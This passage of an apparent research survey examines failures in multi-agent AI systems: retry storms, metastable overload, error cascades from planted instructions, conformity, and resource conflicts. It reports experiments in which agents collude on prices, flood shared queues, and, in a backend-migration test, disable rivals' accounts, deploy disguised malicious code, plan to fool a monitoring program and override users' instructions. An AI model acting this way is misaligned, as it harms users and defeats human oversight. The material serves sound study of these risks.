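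The guard in *LCM* requires a subagent to state which part of its work it is handing off and which part it will still do itself before it creates another subagent. The rule does not apply to the first agent, to read-only agents that can't create others, or to an agent that splits its task into parallel parts. The system's evaluation contained no runaway delegation, which is encouraging, but runs without the guard would be needed to show how often it happens otherwise. An agent could also satisfy the rule by keeping a trivial share, such as "review the result", and passing on everything else.

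### How three attempts become 81 calls

Retrying a failed call is sensible for an agent that considers only its own task, but it causes problems when several layers retry independently. Suppose an orchestrator gives a task to a lead agent, which calls a coding agent, which uses a tool program, which queries a search service. Each of the four callers tries up to three times before reporting failure to the layer above.

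If the search service is down, the tool program calls it 3 times and gives up. The coding agent tries the tool program 3 times, which makes 9 calls to the service. The lead tries the coding agent 3 times, for 27 calls, and the orchestrator tries the lead 3 times:

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3⁴ = 81

With *a* attempts at each of *d* levels, the maximum number of calls is *a*^*d*. The IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* gives the same formula. Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* gives a five-level example in which load reaches 243 times the normal level. Three retries after a first attempt make four attempts, so four levels can produce up to 4⁴ = 256 calls.

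The multiplication is almost invisible while things are going well. If each call to the search service fails with probability p, independently of the others, the calls continue until one succeeds or 81 have failed, so the expected number is

(1 − p⁸¹) / (1 − p).

That is 1.1 calls at a failure rate of 10%, 2 at 50% and 10 at 90%. The number climbs towards 81 only as p approaches 1. In a test with occasional errors, retries will therefore seem to add few calls, and the full load will arrive when the service is least able to handle it.

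No agent in this example exceeds its limit of three attempts, yet together they can flood the service. In a fixed workflow, an engineer knows d and can calculate the maximum number of calls beforehand. When agents decide for themselves when to delegate, d depends on the run, and each extra layer of delegation triples the maximum. Retries also repeat the agents' own work. The lead agent does its job three times and the coding agent nine times, which adds to the token cost.

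Amazon usually retries at a single point in the stack. In the example, retrying only at the bottom would limit the number of calls to three. Retrying only at the top would discard the work the lower layers had already done, which is expensive if those layers are language models. Either way, someone has to tell the other agents not to retry, and if the agents have different owners, there may be no one who can.

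### Overload that outlasts its cause

When a search service comes back after an outage, the repeated requests waiting for it may overwhelm it again. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this kind of failure, in which a trigger pushes a system into a bad state that persists after the trigger has gone. In the typical case, which Brooker (2021) describes in *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, a queue builds up, so clients stop waiting before their answers arrive and send new requests. The servers then work at full speed on requests that clients have already abandoned.

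Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, reproduce the effect with a small model. A server can handle 35 requests per time step, and clients send 30. A client program resends every unanswered request every four steps. Normally the server has 5 units of capacity to spare. If a surge leaves P requests unanswered, the client program adds about P/4 repeats per step, and these exceed the spare capacity when

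P/4 > 35 − 30, that is, when P > 20.

The server catches up after a short surge, but after a longer one, repeated requests fill the queue. The server then spends its time on requests it has already answered, and the backlog grows without limit even though clients are back to sending only 30 new requests per step.

Each part of this system tends to recover if the other is working normally. The server clears its queue when fewer than 35 items arrive per step, and the client program clears its list when answers arrive faster than new requests. But when they run together, what each part does to recover disturbs the other. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that, if components are stable alone and able to settle together, such a failure requires a cycle in which each component can push the next away from its stable state. An engineer can look for these cycles by checking components in pairs, if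 there is a map of which components affect which others.

In the model, the server also recovers without extra capacity if it handles new requests before repeats, or if the client program waits longer after each failed attempt. Bronson and colleagues, whom Brooker quotes, regard the feedback loop as the root cause because many different triggers can start it.

These failures are well documented in cloud computing. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) identified 21 in hundreds of public incident reports, with outages lasting from 1.5 to 73.5 hours. Retries sustained more than half of them. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' mistakes or hidden bugs, but the loops that kept the failures going came from features working as designed. The paper also explains that operators accept the risk in return for extra capacity. If a cache answers 90% of requests,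 a database that can answer 300 per second can support 3,000, but it is overloaded if the cache fails.

All of those incidents come from conventional services, so they are weak evidence of how often groups of agents fail this way. The conditions for this failure are easy to find, though. An agent that has heard nothing from a helper for ten minutes might give the same job to a second helper, which is sensible if the first has crashed. But if the helpers are silent because they are busy, each duplicate job adds to their load, and the group can stay overloaded long after the original rush of work has ended.

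### 147 incidents on one platform

Much of the evidence on how agents get stuck in practice comes from a single commercial platform, whose agents write, test and repair software. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) analyses 147 incidents on this platform. It turns a project description into delegated tasks and schedules them along a dependency graph that is fixed before the agents start. The platform's builders recorded the incidents as they diagnosed them, and for most of them showed that undoing the fix brought the failure back.

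In one incident, an agent that was supposed to verify finished work made an identical tool call 54 times in eleven minutes, until a person killed the run. Many systems guard against runaway calls with a circuit breaker, which is software that blocks further calls once too many have failed. Every call here succeeded, so this kind of breaker could not have stopped the agent. According to Shaikh and colleagues, agents on the platform usually fail this way, through a series of successful actions that no longer changes anything.

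The platform now also uses progress-based breakers, which stop an agent when its actions have no new effect. One trips after four identical tool calls, and another after four turns in which the agent gets no new information and changes nothing. The second breaker compares file contents, so rereading a file counts as progress only if the file has changed. An earlier version mistook agents checking their own edits for agents making no progress.

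#### A progress signal that could not move

This kind of breaker needs an accurate measure of progress. The platform's stall detector compared the identifiers reported by successive failed repair attempts and stopped the repair if they stayed the same. For one class of failure, the identifier was the name of the failing check, which does not change whether an agent has fixed four defects or none. The detector therefore marked every such repair as stalled in the third round.

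One run ended with three working components, although all six had been working earlier. The detector stopped the leading component while it was still improving. Its tests had first crashed before they could start, then five had failed, then two, and both remaining failures needed only one missing dictionary key. A second mechanism was supposed to grant extra attempts to repairs that were making progress, but it read the same constant as the detector and could never grant any.

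The builders changed both mechanisms to ignore identifiers that a repair method always produces. When they replayed old evidence, the improving repair continued and a stuck one still stopped. This is good evidence that they found the cause, but the new breaker's error rate is still unknown because the platform does not yet record each reason for refusing work separately.

#### Checks that blocked correct work

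Shaikh and colleagues count twelve incidents in which the platform's own checks and controls, including the faulty stall detector, blocked correct work. In the most wasteful incident, the platform misidentified where a defect was and let the agent read and edit only files that did not contain it. The agent used 107 turns without an accepted edit.

Another check called the finished application's services to see whether they worked. It supported only one login method, and the services used a different one, so they correctly rejected its calls. The check reported the same problem six times over about an hour, and no repair to the application could have made it pass. A progress-based breaker would correctly detect that an agent in this position is making no progress, but it would stop the agent when the fault is in the check.

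The builders responded by testing the checks. At startup, the platform runs thirteen checks on a collection of work known to be correct, and it does not start if any check rejects that work. This test takes about 36 milliseconds. The builders also changed a restriction on files so that it lets a file through after blocking it twice, reasoning that an agent that keeps asking for a file may have a good reason. In one run this change let through five files, including one that had been blocked the day before, causing a component to fail.

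#### Repairs and repeats

Two incidents involved more than one agent or attempt. In the first, two components caused a test to fail, but the platform reopened five because it selected every component connected with the tested scenario. Agents then tried to repair the three faultless components and broke working code. After a change to the selection rule, the platform reopened only two components for the same kind of failure.

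The second case involved work that the platform repeated. A service wrote its events to a log outside the area that the platform cleans between attempts. After six checks over four hours, the log held 21 events, and a test that expected exactly one new event failed because the log still contained old ones. No improvement to the code could have made the test pass. In ordinary software, a developer can attach a unique key to an operation so that repeating it has no further effect, but this can't be done in advance for operations that an agent invents while it works. Shaikh and colleagues propose a ledger that recognises repeated effects by their content, but they have not built it.

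#### What carries over to groups that organise themselves

The study has no comparison group, and the platform was changing for other reasons while its builders added the safeguards. The builders diagnosed their own system and wrote down the failures that seemed worth recording, so twelve in 147 is not a rate. The platform also has unusually many checks, which give it more chances to block good work than a system with fewer checks would have.

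The platform's agents did not choose their collaborators, so the incidents are not evidence that letting agents choose causes failures or makes them worse. The 54-call loop involved one agent and could have happened without a group. It does show that a run can have a perfect success rate and make no progress, however the agents are connected. The mistaken repairs are more relevant to links formed at runtime, because the platform decided during the run which components to reopen, although it followed a fixed rule instead of leaving the choice to an agent.

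A circuit breaker that monitors agents individually can also miss repetition in a group that forms its own structure. If six agents each make the same useless call three times and then delegate the task to the next, the group makes 18 identical calls without tripping a breaker set to react to four from one agent. A counter shared by the whole run would catch this if the calls matched exactly, but not if each agent phrased its request a little differently. In that case, a monitor would have to follow the task from agent to agent and compare what each one accomplished.

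## Errors and false agreement that spread between agents

A group of agents can finish its task on time and unanimously agree on a wrong answer. This is harder to notice than a stall, which leaves the task visibly unfinished. One agent's mistake may have spread to the others, or all the agents may have been prone to the same mistake from the start.

### How a mistake becomes a premise

Suppose a research agent finds an old web page and writes in the team's notes that a payment service accepts 100 requests a minute. The limit is now 20. A coding agent reads the notes and writes a program that sends 90 a minute. A testing agent builds a simulated service with the limit from the notes, and the program passes. A reviewer compares the program, the tests and the notes, and finds that they agree. All three got the limit from the same web page, but the reviewer can't see this unless somebody recorded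 the source.

The coding agent could rely on the false number without repeating it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output implies the claim or its conclusion depends on it. A text search for "100" would miss the program, though it would find the notes.

### When an error dies out and when it grows

Suppose three agents read each output, and each adopts an error in it with probability 0.3. An agent that holds the error then produces 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 new adopters on average. If each new adopter also has three new readers, the average number of new adopters shrinks by a tenth at every step, so the error tends to die out. It can still do damage before then, because it reaches an average of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 agents, counting the one that made the mistake.

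Now suppose that each agent gains a fourth reader during the run, while each reader's chance of adopting the error stays the same. The average becomes 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, so the error can spread to more agents at each step. After ten steps, the expected number of new adopters is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, compared with 0.35 when there were three readers. The error still dies out about 60% of the time, because the first few readers may all reject it. Otherwise it keeps spreading until there are no new agents left to reach. A designer who relied on the declared graph, which shows three readers per agent, would have expected the error to die out.

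The calculation assumes that each reader is seeing the claim for the first time, that readers decide independently and with the same probability, and that nobody corrects the error later. In a small team, some agents read the claim more than once. An agent that reads it twice has a 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 chance of adopting it, or more if it treats the repetition as confirmation.

Agents that run on the same model also tend to make the same decisions. If the four readers of an output always adopt or reject an error together, the average is still 1.2, but the error dies out about 88% of the time. When it does spread, all four readers adopt it. A few clean test runs are therefore weak evidence that such a group is safe.

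### One planted error in six frameworks

The model in *From Spark to Fire* drops the assumption that every reader is new. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i holds the false claim at round t. Then

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

where the product covers every agent j whose output agent i reads. The first term is the chance that agent i already held the claim and has not dropped it, which happens with probability δ per round. The second is the chance that it newly adopts the claim from at least one of the agents it reads, each of which can pass it on with probability β.

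While few agents hold the claim, it grows if

βρ > δ.

Here ρ is the spectral radius of the graph, a measure of how strongly its links feed back into one another. If every agent reads k others, ρ equals k. In the branching example, each adopter passes the error on only once, so δ = 1. The condition fails for three readers (0.9) and holds for four (1.2).

This condition can miss serious failures. In a chain where each agent reads only the one before it, nothing feeds back, so ρ is 0 and the condition never holds. Yet when Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword in five-agent chains, it reached 92% of the agents on average. An error can reach every agent in a chain without multiplying, as long as each agent passes it on. The researchers treat the condition as a heuristic and assume that the graph stays the same, but ρ can change whenever an agent in a self-organising group opens a new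 link.

The main experiment used teams of three or four agents in six common frameworks, with a plausible but outdated notice about a moved data source planted in the first agent's standing instructions. MetaGPT and LangChain arranged the agents in a chain, LangGraph and CrewAI in a star around a manager, and AutoGen and CAMEL in a mesh where every agent read a shared conversation. By the end, every agent had adopted the error in all the frameworks except LangChain, where 89.2% of agents did. Some teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

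In the star-shaped teams, how far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. An error planted in the manager reached every agent, but one planted in a worker reached only 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI, because the manager had to accept it first. If workers could also write to one another, errors could spread without going through the manager.

The wording of the false claim also mattered. A bare claim inserted as an ordinary message rarely affected the final result, although it did so in 46.7% of MetaGPT's runs on mathematical tasks. A claim presented as company policy or as verified by an administrator corrupted 85–100% of final results in every framework except CrewAI, where it corrupted 32–52%. An agent's unintentional error would probably have an effect somewhere between these two. The near-total spread in the main experiment is probably close to the worst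 case, because agents are supposed to trust their standing instructions.

The remedy is a program that intercepts every message and splits it into single claims. It releases claims that follow from ones it has already confirmed and returns contradictory claims to the sender for rewriting. Depending on the setting, it sends uncertain claims on with a warning or checks them first. The program's lowest-token setting kept the error out of the final result in 89% of runs and the strictest in 94%, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages. The strictest setting used about 57,600 tokens per usable clean result, the lowest-token setting 21,200 and self-review 12,700.

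The program had to block bad claims as well as detect them. When it could only detect them, 3.1% of runs ended clean, compared with 2.2% with no defence. It also needs a reliable source to check claims against, and here the researchers had built the knowledge base themselves. In the payment example, the program would help only if its reference material contained the current limit and the team's notes passed through the program.

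### What a central checker changes

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. It tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark, with the same tools, prompts and computing budget. In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator checks the agents' work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate as equals. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct contact between agents.

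| Structure | "Error amplification" | Tasks solved | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |

The last column follows from the success rates. (Kim and colleagues give a slightly higher range for teams, about 1.1 to 1.3.)

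The amplification figures estimate, from the tokens in each trace, how much extra work coordination failures cause. The figure of 17 for independent teams doesn't mean that they fail 17 times as often as one agent. The single agent already failed 53.4% of the tasks, so no team could fail more than 1.87 times as often. The figures did not help to predict success once the researchers had accounted for other measures of coordination (p = 0.658). Independent teams have the highest figure, although their agents can't pass errors to one another.

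*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a way to check such numbers by limiting the ratio of a team's failure rate to a single agent's. If n agents work on separate subtasks and make independent errors, and any surviving error makes the whole result fail, the ratio is at most n. If a central checker catches a share d of the errors, the limit falls to n(1 − d), so with four agents it must catch three-quarters of them to bring the limit down to 1. The paper compares its limits with the 17.2 and 4.4 in the table. However, the teams behind those figures had at most four agents, so 17.2 is far above the limit and must measure something other than this ratio.

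The types of error that Kim and colleagues found are better evidence for central checking. Agents working alone left out necessary context in 15.8–25.2% of cases, while centralised teams did so in 8.3%. But more structure did not always help. Coordination failures, such as misread messages or conflicting assignments, rose from 1.8% in centralised teams to 12.4% in hybrid ones.

Later studies are relevant to these findings but did not repeat the experiment. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into six kinds of workflow running on three Qwen models, using questions that require several documents to answer. An error in the input that all agents shared lowered accuracy by 16–27 percentage points on average, whereas an error given to a single agent lowered it by about 2–4. In one mesh, the shared error cut accuracy from 38% to 8%.

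The small effect of a single agent's error in Yu and colleagues' study does not necessarily contradict the near-total spread in *From Spark to Fire*. Yu and colleagues measured correct final answers, not the share of agents that adopted the claim, and they altered an input rather than standing instructions. Both studies found that an error does much more harm when it appears where many agents read it.

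Yu and colleagues also measured how each agent's output changes when its input contains an error, then combined these responses along the links used in the run. Their predictions of how strongly each group would respond had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured responses, compared with 0.47 for a direct prediction from the initial error that ignored the links. So an engineer can predict much of the spread from how the agents behave individually, but only by knowing the links between them. When the structure forms at runtime, those links aren't known until the agents have made their choices.

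*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) tested groups of up to 128 agents. Its conventional teams showed the diminishing or negative returns reported in earlier work. In the paper's own design, agents publish findings in a shared datastore and never wait for a particular agent. Seven healthy agents scored 19.4% both with and without an eighth that failed at every step. Because the eighth agent published nothing, this result shows that the group can tolerate a missing agent but doesn't test whether it can tolerate one that publishes convincing errors.

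Single measurements of groups like these warrant some caution. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) reports scaling exponents of 1.76 and 2.44 for the same task in two sessions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Results varied most between sessions when the task let agents organise themselves, and much less when it fixed how they coordinated.

### Agents that are wrong together

An error can appear throughout a group without spreading if the agents share whatever caused it. Suppose five agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and decide by majority vote. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is correct with probability

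0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.94.

If the five always give the same answer, the majority is right only 80% of the time, no better than one agent. Real groups probably fall in between. If the agents share a single judgement on half the questions and judge independently on the rest, the majority is right 87% of the time. Adding voters to such a group barely helps. With 25 agents, the majority is right about 90% of the time, whereas it would be right more than 99.9% of the time if all 25 judged every question independently.

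Correlation also makes agreement misleading. If five agents are each wrong on one question in five and their errors are independent, all five are wrong on about one question in 3,125, so a unanimous answer is very strong evidence. With perfectly correlated errors, that rate rises to one in five. Someone who sees only the matching answers can't tell whether the agents' errors are correlated.

In experiments published in August 2026, Anthropic found that agents running on the same model often make identical choices even when they have many options. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop that assigned no subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. When a swarm had to create something impressive, over half the agents built either a ray tracer, which renders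 images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

These shared preferences show that 30 agents can provide far fewer than 30 independent judgments. Because they are preferences and not false beliefs, they do not measure how often such agents would make the same factual mistake. Anthropic expects more variety in ordinary use, where agents have different histories and run on different models.

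Mixing models, an obvious remedy, brought little benefit when Kim and colleagues tested it on a web-browsing benchmark. Decentralised mixed teams gained 2.0 percentage points, mostly because of the stronger model. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 points below teams that used only the stronger model.

### Facts that never reach the decision

Groups can also agree on the wrong answer when their members hold different information. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same two points for Xu, and each knows one point for Young that the others don't. Every agent sees two points for Xu and one for Young, but the group has two for Xu and four for Young. If they discuss only what they have in common, they will choose Xu.

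Anthropic gave groups of four agents problems that psychologists call hidden profiles, in which the facts are split among the members and the group must pool them to identify the better option. The agents discussed a choice about hiring, investment or property and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups running on the other models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

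Most of the groups did worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two options, because the facts they had in common pointed to the wrong one. The agents could all talk to one another, so a missing link did not cause the failure. An interaction graph might show plenty of contact without showing whether any message contained the decisive fact. The scores alone do not show whether agents kept their private facts to themselves or mentioned them and failed to persuade the rest.

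Agents can also make the opposite mistake and trust a bad source. In another Anthropic test, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have caught the liar by comparing them, but nobody warned it that a source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Making agents more sceptical in general would help here but make hidden profiles harder to solve, because an agent that alone holds a decisive fact also contradicts everyone else.

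### Agents that defer to a majority or an expert

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (first released as *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*), Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set up groups of agents in which most members were wrong. In one test, seven agents found a false news story in popular outlets, and three found the correction in specialist sources. After five rounds of discussion, a summarising agent judged whether the story was true. Its prompt told it to weigh the evidence and did not mention following the majority, but it gave the wrong verdict in six of ten runs.

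With only ten runs, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The researchers also told the seven agents to base their confidence on authority and popularity, which favoured the false story. There was no comparison with sides of equal size, so the effect of numbers can't be separated from the effect of those signals.

A second test separated them better by varying which side had the majority. A moderator had to choose a remedy for an overheating phone, and the correct one was a software patch. The moderator usually followed the majority, whether it was right or wrong. When the moderator initially favoured the patch but seven analysts opposed it and three engineers supported it, the moderator chose the wrong remedy in all four runs. When it initially favoured the wrong remedy and seven engineers argued against three analysts, it switched to the patch in three of four runs.

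A cue about status had an even larger effect. Huang and colleagues built a chain of five medical agents, in which the second proposed the correct treatment and the third, playing a biased senior clinician, proposed a wrong one. The last two agents audited the plan and wrote the final version. When their prompts did not mention the clinician's experience, the final plan was correct in all ten runs. When their prompts described the clinician as highly experienced but also warned that authorities can be mistaken, it was wrong in all ten. The clinician was faulty by design, so this is a cascade from a bad component, but it shows that a small change to the prompts can disable a downstream check.

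Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are less prone to this. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models reach near-total consensus and correct almost no errors, while small ones stay more independent. It suggests that better models write more persuasive arguments, which makes other agents more likely to defer. In Anthropic's hidden-profile results, by contrast, groups did better as their models became more capable. The tasks are different, though, and a group can get better at pooling facts without getting better at resisting a mistake stated confidently.

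### Whether an agent that defers is still healthy

Huang and colleagues define conformity as moving towards the majority view more often than an agent would on its private evidence alone. By this definition, almost any learning from colleagues is conformity, including learning that makes sense. Suppose an agent that is right 80% of the time favours X, and four equally reliable colleagues favour Y. Each opinion shifts the odds by a factor of 4. If the colleagues judged independently and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of Y are

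4⁴ : 4 = 64 : 1.

The agent should defer, because Y is about 98% likely to be right. But if the other three colleagues copied the first, their four votes provide no more evidence than one, and Y is only 50% likely to be right. The agent may see the same four messages in both cases.

An agent's health depends only on its own instructions, inputs and actions, which often don't show whether the other agents copied one another. An agent that weighs the apparent evidence sensibly can therefore be healthy even when it follows a wrong majority. If the other agents also met their requirements, the group's false agreement is an emergent failure.

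Other cases are local faults. An agent instructed to report every relevant fact has broken its instructions if it omits one that would have changed the decision, even if every other agent agreed. The news summariser is harder to judge. Its job was to weigh the evidence, and an observer would have to read its reasoning to tell whether it did so or just adopted the majority view.

A designer can make these cases easier to tell apart by requiring each agent to record its evidence and its own judgement before it reads anyone else's. An agent that withholds a decisive fact then breaks a rule that an observer can check. The record would also show whether four agents already agreed before the discussion or one agent's opinion spread to the others. It can't rule out a shared bias, because four agents on the same model may reach the same wrong answer without reading one another's work.

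## Conflicts over shared resources and incompatible goals

Agents can make one another fail without exchanging any messages. For example, the service agents that together broke a compensation cap affected one another through a shared ledger. A shared budget or codebase can link agents in the same way. Each request in a queue makes the rest wait longer, and a seller's price in a market changes how much its competitors sell.

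These links can appear suddenly. If a queue can process 100 jobs an hour and ten agents each submit nine an hour, hardly any job waits. If each agent submits eleven, a backlog grows and every agent delays the others, although none may know that the others exist.

### 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs

In one experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. Agents that had no other way to coordinate soon wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

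An agent can get more of a shared resource by sending more requests for it. Suppose a system accepts ten jobs a minute, chosen at random from the requests it receives, and ten agents each send one request a second. Each agent gets one job accepted per minute on average. If one of them starts sending 30 requests a second, it makes 30 of every 39 requests and gets an average of 7.7 jobs accepted per minute, while the others get about 0.26 each. The others then have a good reason to do the same. Once all ten send 30 requests a second, each is back to an average of one job a minute, but the system has 30 times as many requests to handle as at the start. If handling requests uses capacity, every agent ends up worse off than before.

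When agents flood a shared resource with requests, the result is what economists call a tragedy of the commons. Unless an agent's instructions limit how often it may send requests, it has broken no local requirement, so the flood is an emergent failure. It is more likely when agents run on the same model, because they tend to discover the same tactic at about the same time.

Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules, but expects the result to depend on their prompts and on how willing the model is to collaborate. Another of its experiments gives some reason to doubt that a forum would work. The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if everyone cooperates. They could communicate, but still all betrayed one another at the same time. A limit enforced by the queue's software would not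 require the agents to agree, though an agent could get around a per-agent limit by creating more agents.

Such failures also occur outside experiments. Anthropic's *The political economy of multi-agent governance* (2026) covers five classic collective failures, including the tragedy of the commons and free riding, and reports that four of the five have appeared in the company's internal systems.

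### Eighty agents in one codebase

In a second experiment, Anthropic told groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a browser-based text fantasy game in 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group had a forum and a shared code repository. To change the game, an agent opened a pull request, a proposal to merge new code into the main version.

Groups running on the older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, merged a much smaller fraction of their pull requests as the groups grew. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

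Group size alone can make conflicts more likely, even if each change works on its own. Suppose any two changes written at the same time have a 2% chance of conflicting. In a group of ten, a change has an 83% chance of avoiding conflict with all nine others. In a group of 80, that chance falls to 20%.

The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but they did so by hardly working together, with most agents keeping their files largely to themselves. Anthropic measured how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents, giving more weight to files that the agent had mostly written itself. An agent that writes every line of its files scores 0, and one that contributes a fifth of each file scores 0.8. Sonnet 5 was the only model that both shared a good deal of code and merged most of its changes.

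None of the games was good. They didn't run at a speed suited to people, and their interfaces were incomprehensible. Assigning roles to the agents, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference. A high merge rate is therefore weak evidence that a group has worked together well. Agents can merge changes easily if they never touch the same files.

Agents do better together when they don't need one another's work. In a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, an agent that missed a flaw did not spoil the others' work. A group of 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents that searched assigned parts of the code separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's finds were outside the assigned parts, and within those parts the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The two methods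 had only 12 finds in common.

### Sellers that keep prices high

Agents that sell in the same market can affect one another through prices alone. Anthropic tested this with a Bertrand game, in which three to eight agents set prices for the same product. Each had the same wholesale cost and was told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

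Matching prices is profitable even for a seller that cares only about itself. Suppose four sellers pay $10 for an item and charge $14, and 100 customers buy from the cheapest seller or split evenly if prices are equal. Each seller earns 25 × $4 = $100 a round. A seller that cuts its price to $13.99 gets all the customers and earns $399, but if the others respond by cutting their prices almost to $10, it earns next to nothing afterwards. It gains $299 once but forgoes about $100 in every later round, so it ends up worse off if at least three more rounds follow. With eight sellers, it ends up worse off only if at least seven more rounds follow, which should make high prices harder to sustain.

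The result also occurs outside Claude models. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a simulated market in which simple learning algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. In a later study, agents built on language models did the same, and small changes to harmless-looking instructions altered how much prices rose.

Whether these agents behaved badly depends on how they kept prices high. Agreeing on a minimum price is illegal for competing companies in most countries, so the agents with a private channel arguably broke a local requirement. Matching a public price is usually legal, so every agent can meet its local requirements while buyers pay uncompetitive prices. The sellers' owners would see no failure, because competitive prices are the buyers' requirement.

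Prices can also rise without anyone benefiting. In 2011, as Baronchelli recounts, two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until a biology textbook cost $23,698,655.93 plus $3.99 for shipping. This can happen if, for example, one program always charges 1% less than its rival and the other charges 25% more. Each full round then multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, so a $40 book would cost about $1.7 million after 50 rounds. Either rule would be harmless if the other seller's price were fixed.

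### Three agents migrating one backend

In the experiments with queues and prices, agents pursued the same kind of goal and got in one another's way. Anthropic also tested goals that could not all be met. It put three instances of one model on separate virtual machines and told each to migrate a shared Python backend, on a fourth machine, to a different target language. None knew at first that the others existed. The experiment imitated something the company had seen in real use. Each run lasted four hours, and each model had 120 runs.

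No outcome could satisfy all three instructions, so the agents should have stopped and asked a person. Instead, with every model tested, they fought one another for control. They quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's user accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing programs, and deployed malicious code disguised as another agent's. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to label its Rust program as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it alone.

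Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups. A run ended by force if an agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The rest never settled. Most Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 runs ended by force or did not settle, while 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. In many truces, agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent admitted that it had "behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", a hidden background program.

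The 98% figure overstates how well Mythos 5 behaved, because some of these truces came only after an agent had locked the others out and then undone the lockout. In several other runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best. The Rust agent considered which measures would look neutral to the others but favour Rust. The losing agents then accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. This ended the conflict peacefully, but the agents had made a decision that belonged to their users.

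The sabotage was not an emergent failure in the strict sense, because the agents were not healthy. An observer could tell from one agent's actions alone that it had disabled another agent's account. The sabotage still required interaction, since an agent alone on the machine would have had no other agent to sabotage.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

The agents in that experiment could not all succeed, but most people who share a resource can reach a reasonable compromise. Paliskara and colleagues tested whether agents acting for such people also reach one. They built 77 scenarios in four environments and tested up to five models in each. They compared a single coordinator agent that serves every user with teams in which each user has a separate agent. In November 2026 they announced MAMUBench, a benchmark of the 74 scenarios from three of these environments, which leaves out the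 fourth, a merge queue.

The teams in this table could exchange messages, and they did worse than the coordinator in every environment:

| Shared resource | Score | Opus 5: coordinator / team | Sonnet 5: coordinator / team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, relative to the optimum | 64% / 30% | 32% / 12% |
| Merge queue | Value of merged changes, relative to the best plan | 92% / 81% | 93% / 78% |
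| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with any displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% / 70.5% | 74.2% / 65.3% |
| Group order or booking | Orders that honour one user's request | Coordinator about twice as often | Coordinator about twice as often |

Teams whose agents could not message one another scored just 7% and 2% on the computing budget and rarely honoured the request in a group order.

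#### A budget that nobody divides

In one of the budget scenarios, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens in total, but they share a budget of 100 million for the night. The jobs start automatically and together use 320,000 tokens a minute, so if the agents don't intervene, the budget runs out after a little over five hours. Nearly all the jobs need fifteen hours, so at most one would finish.

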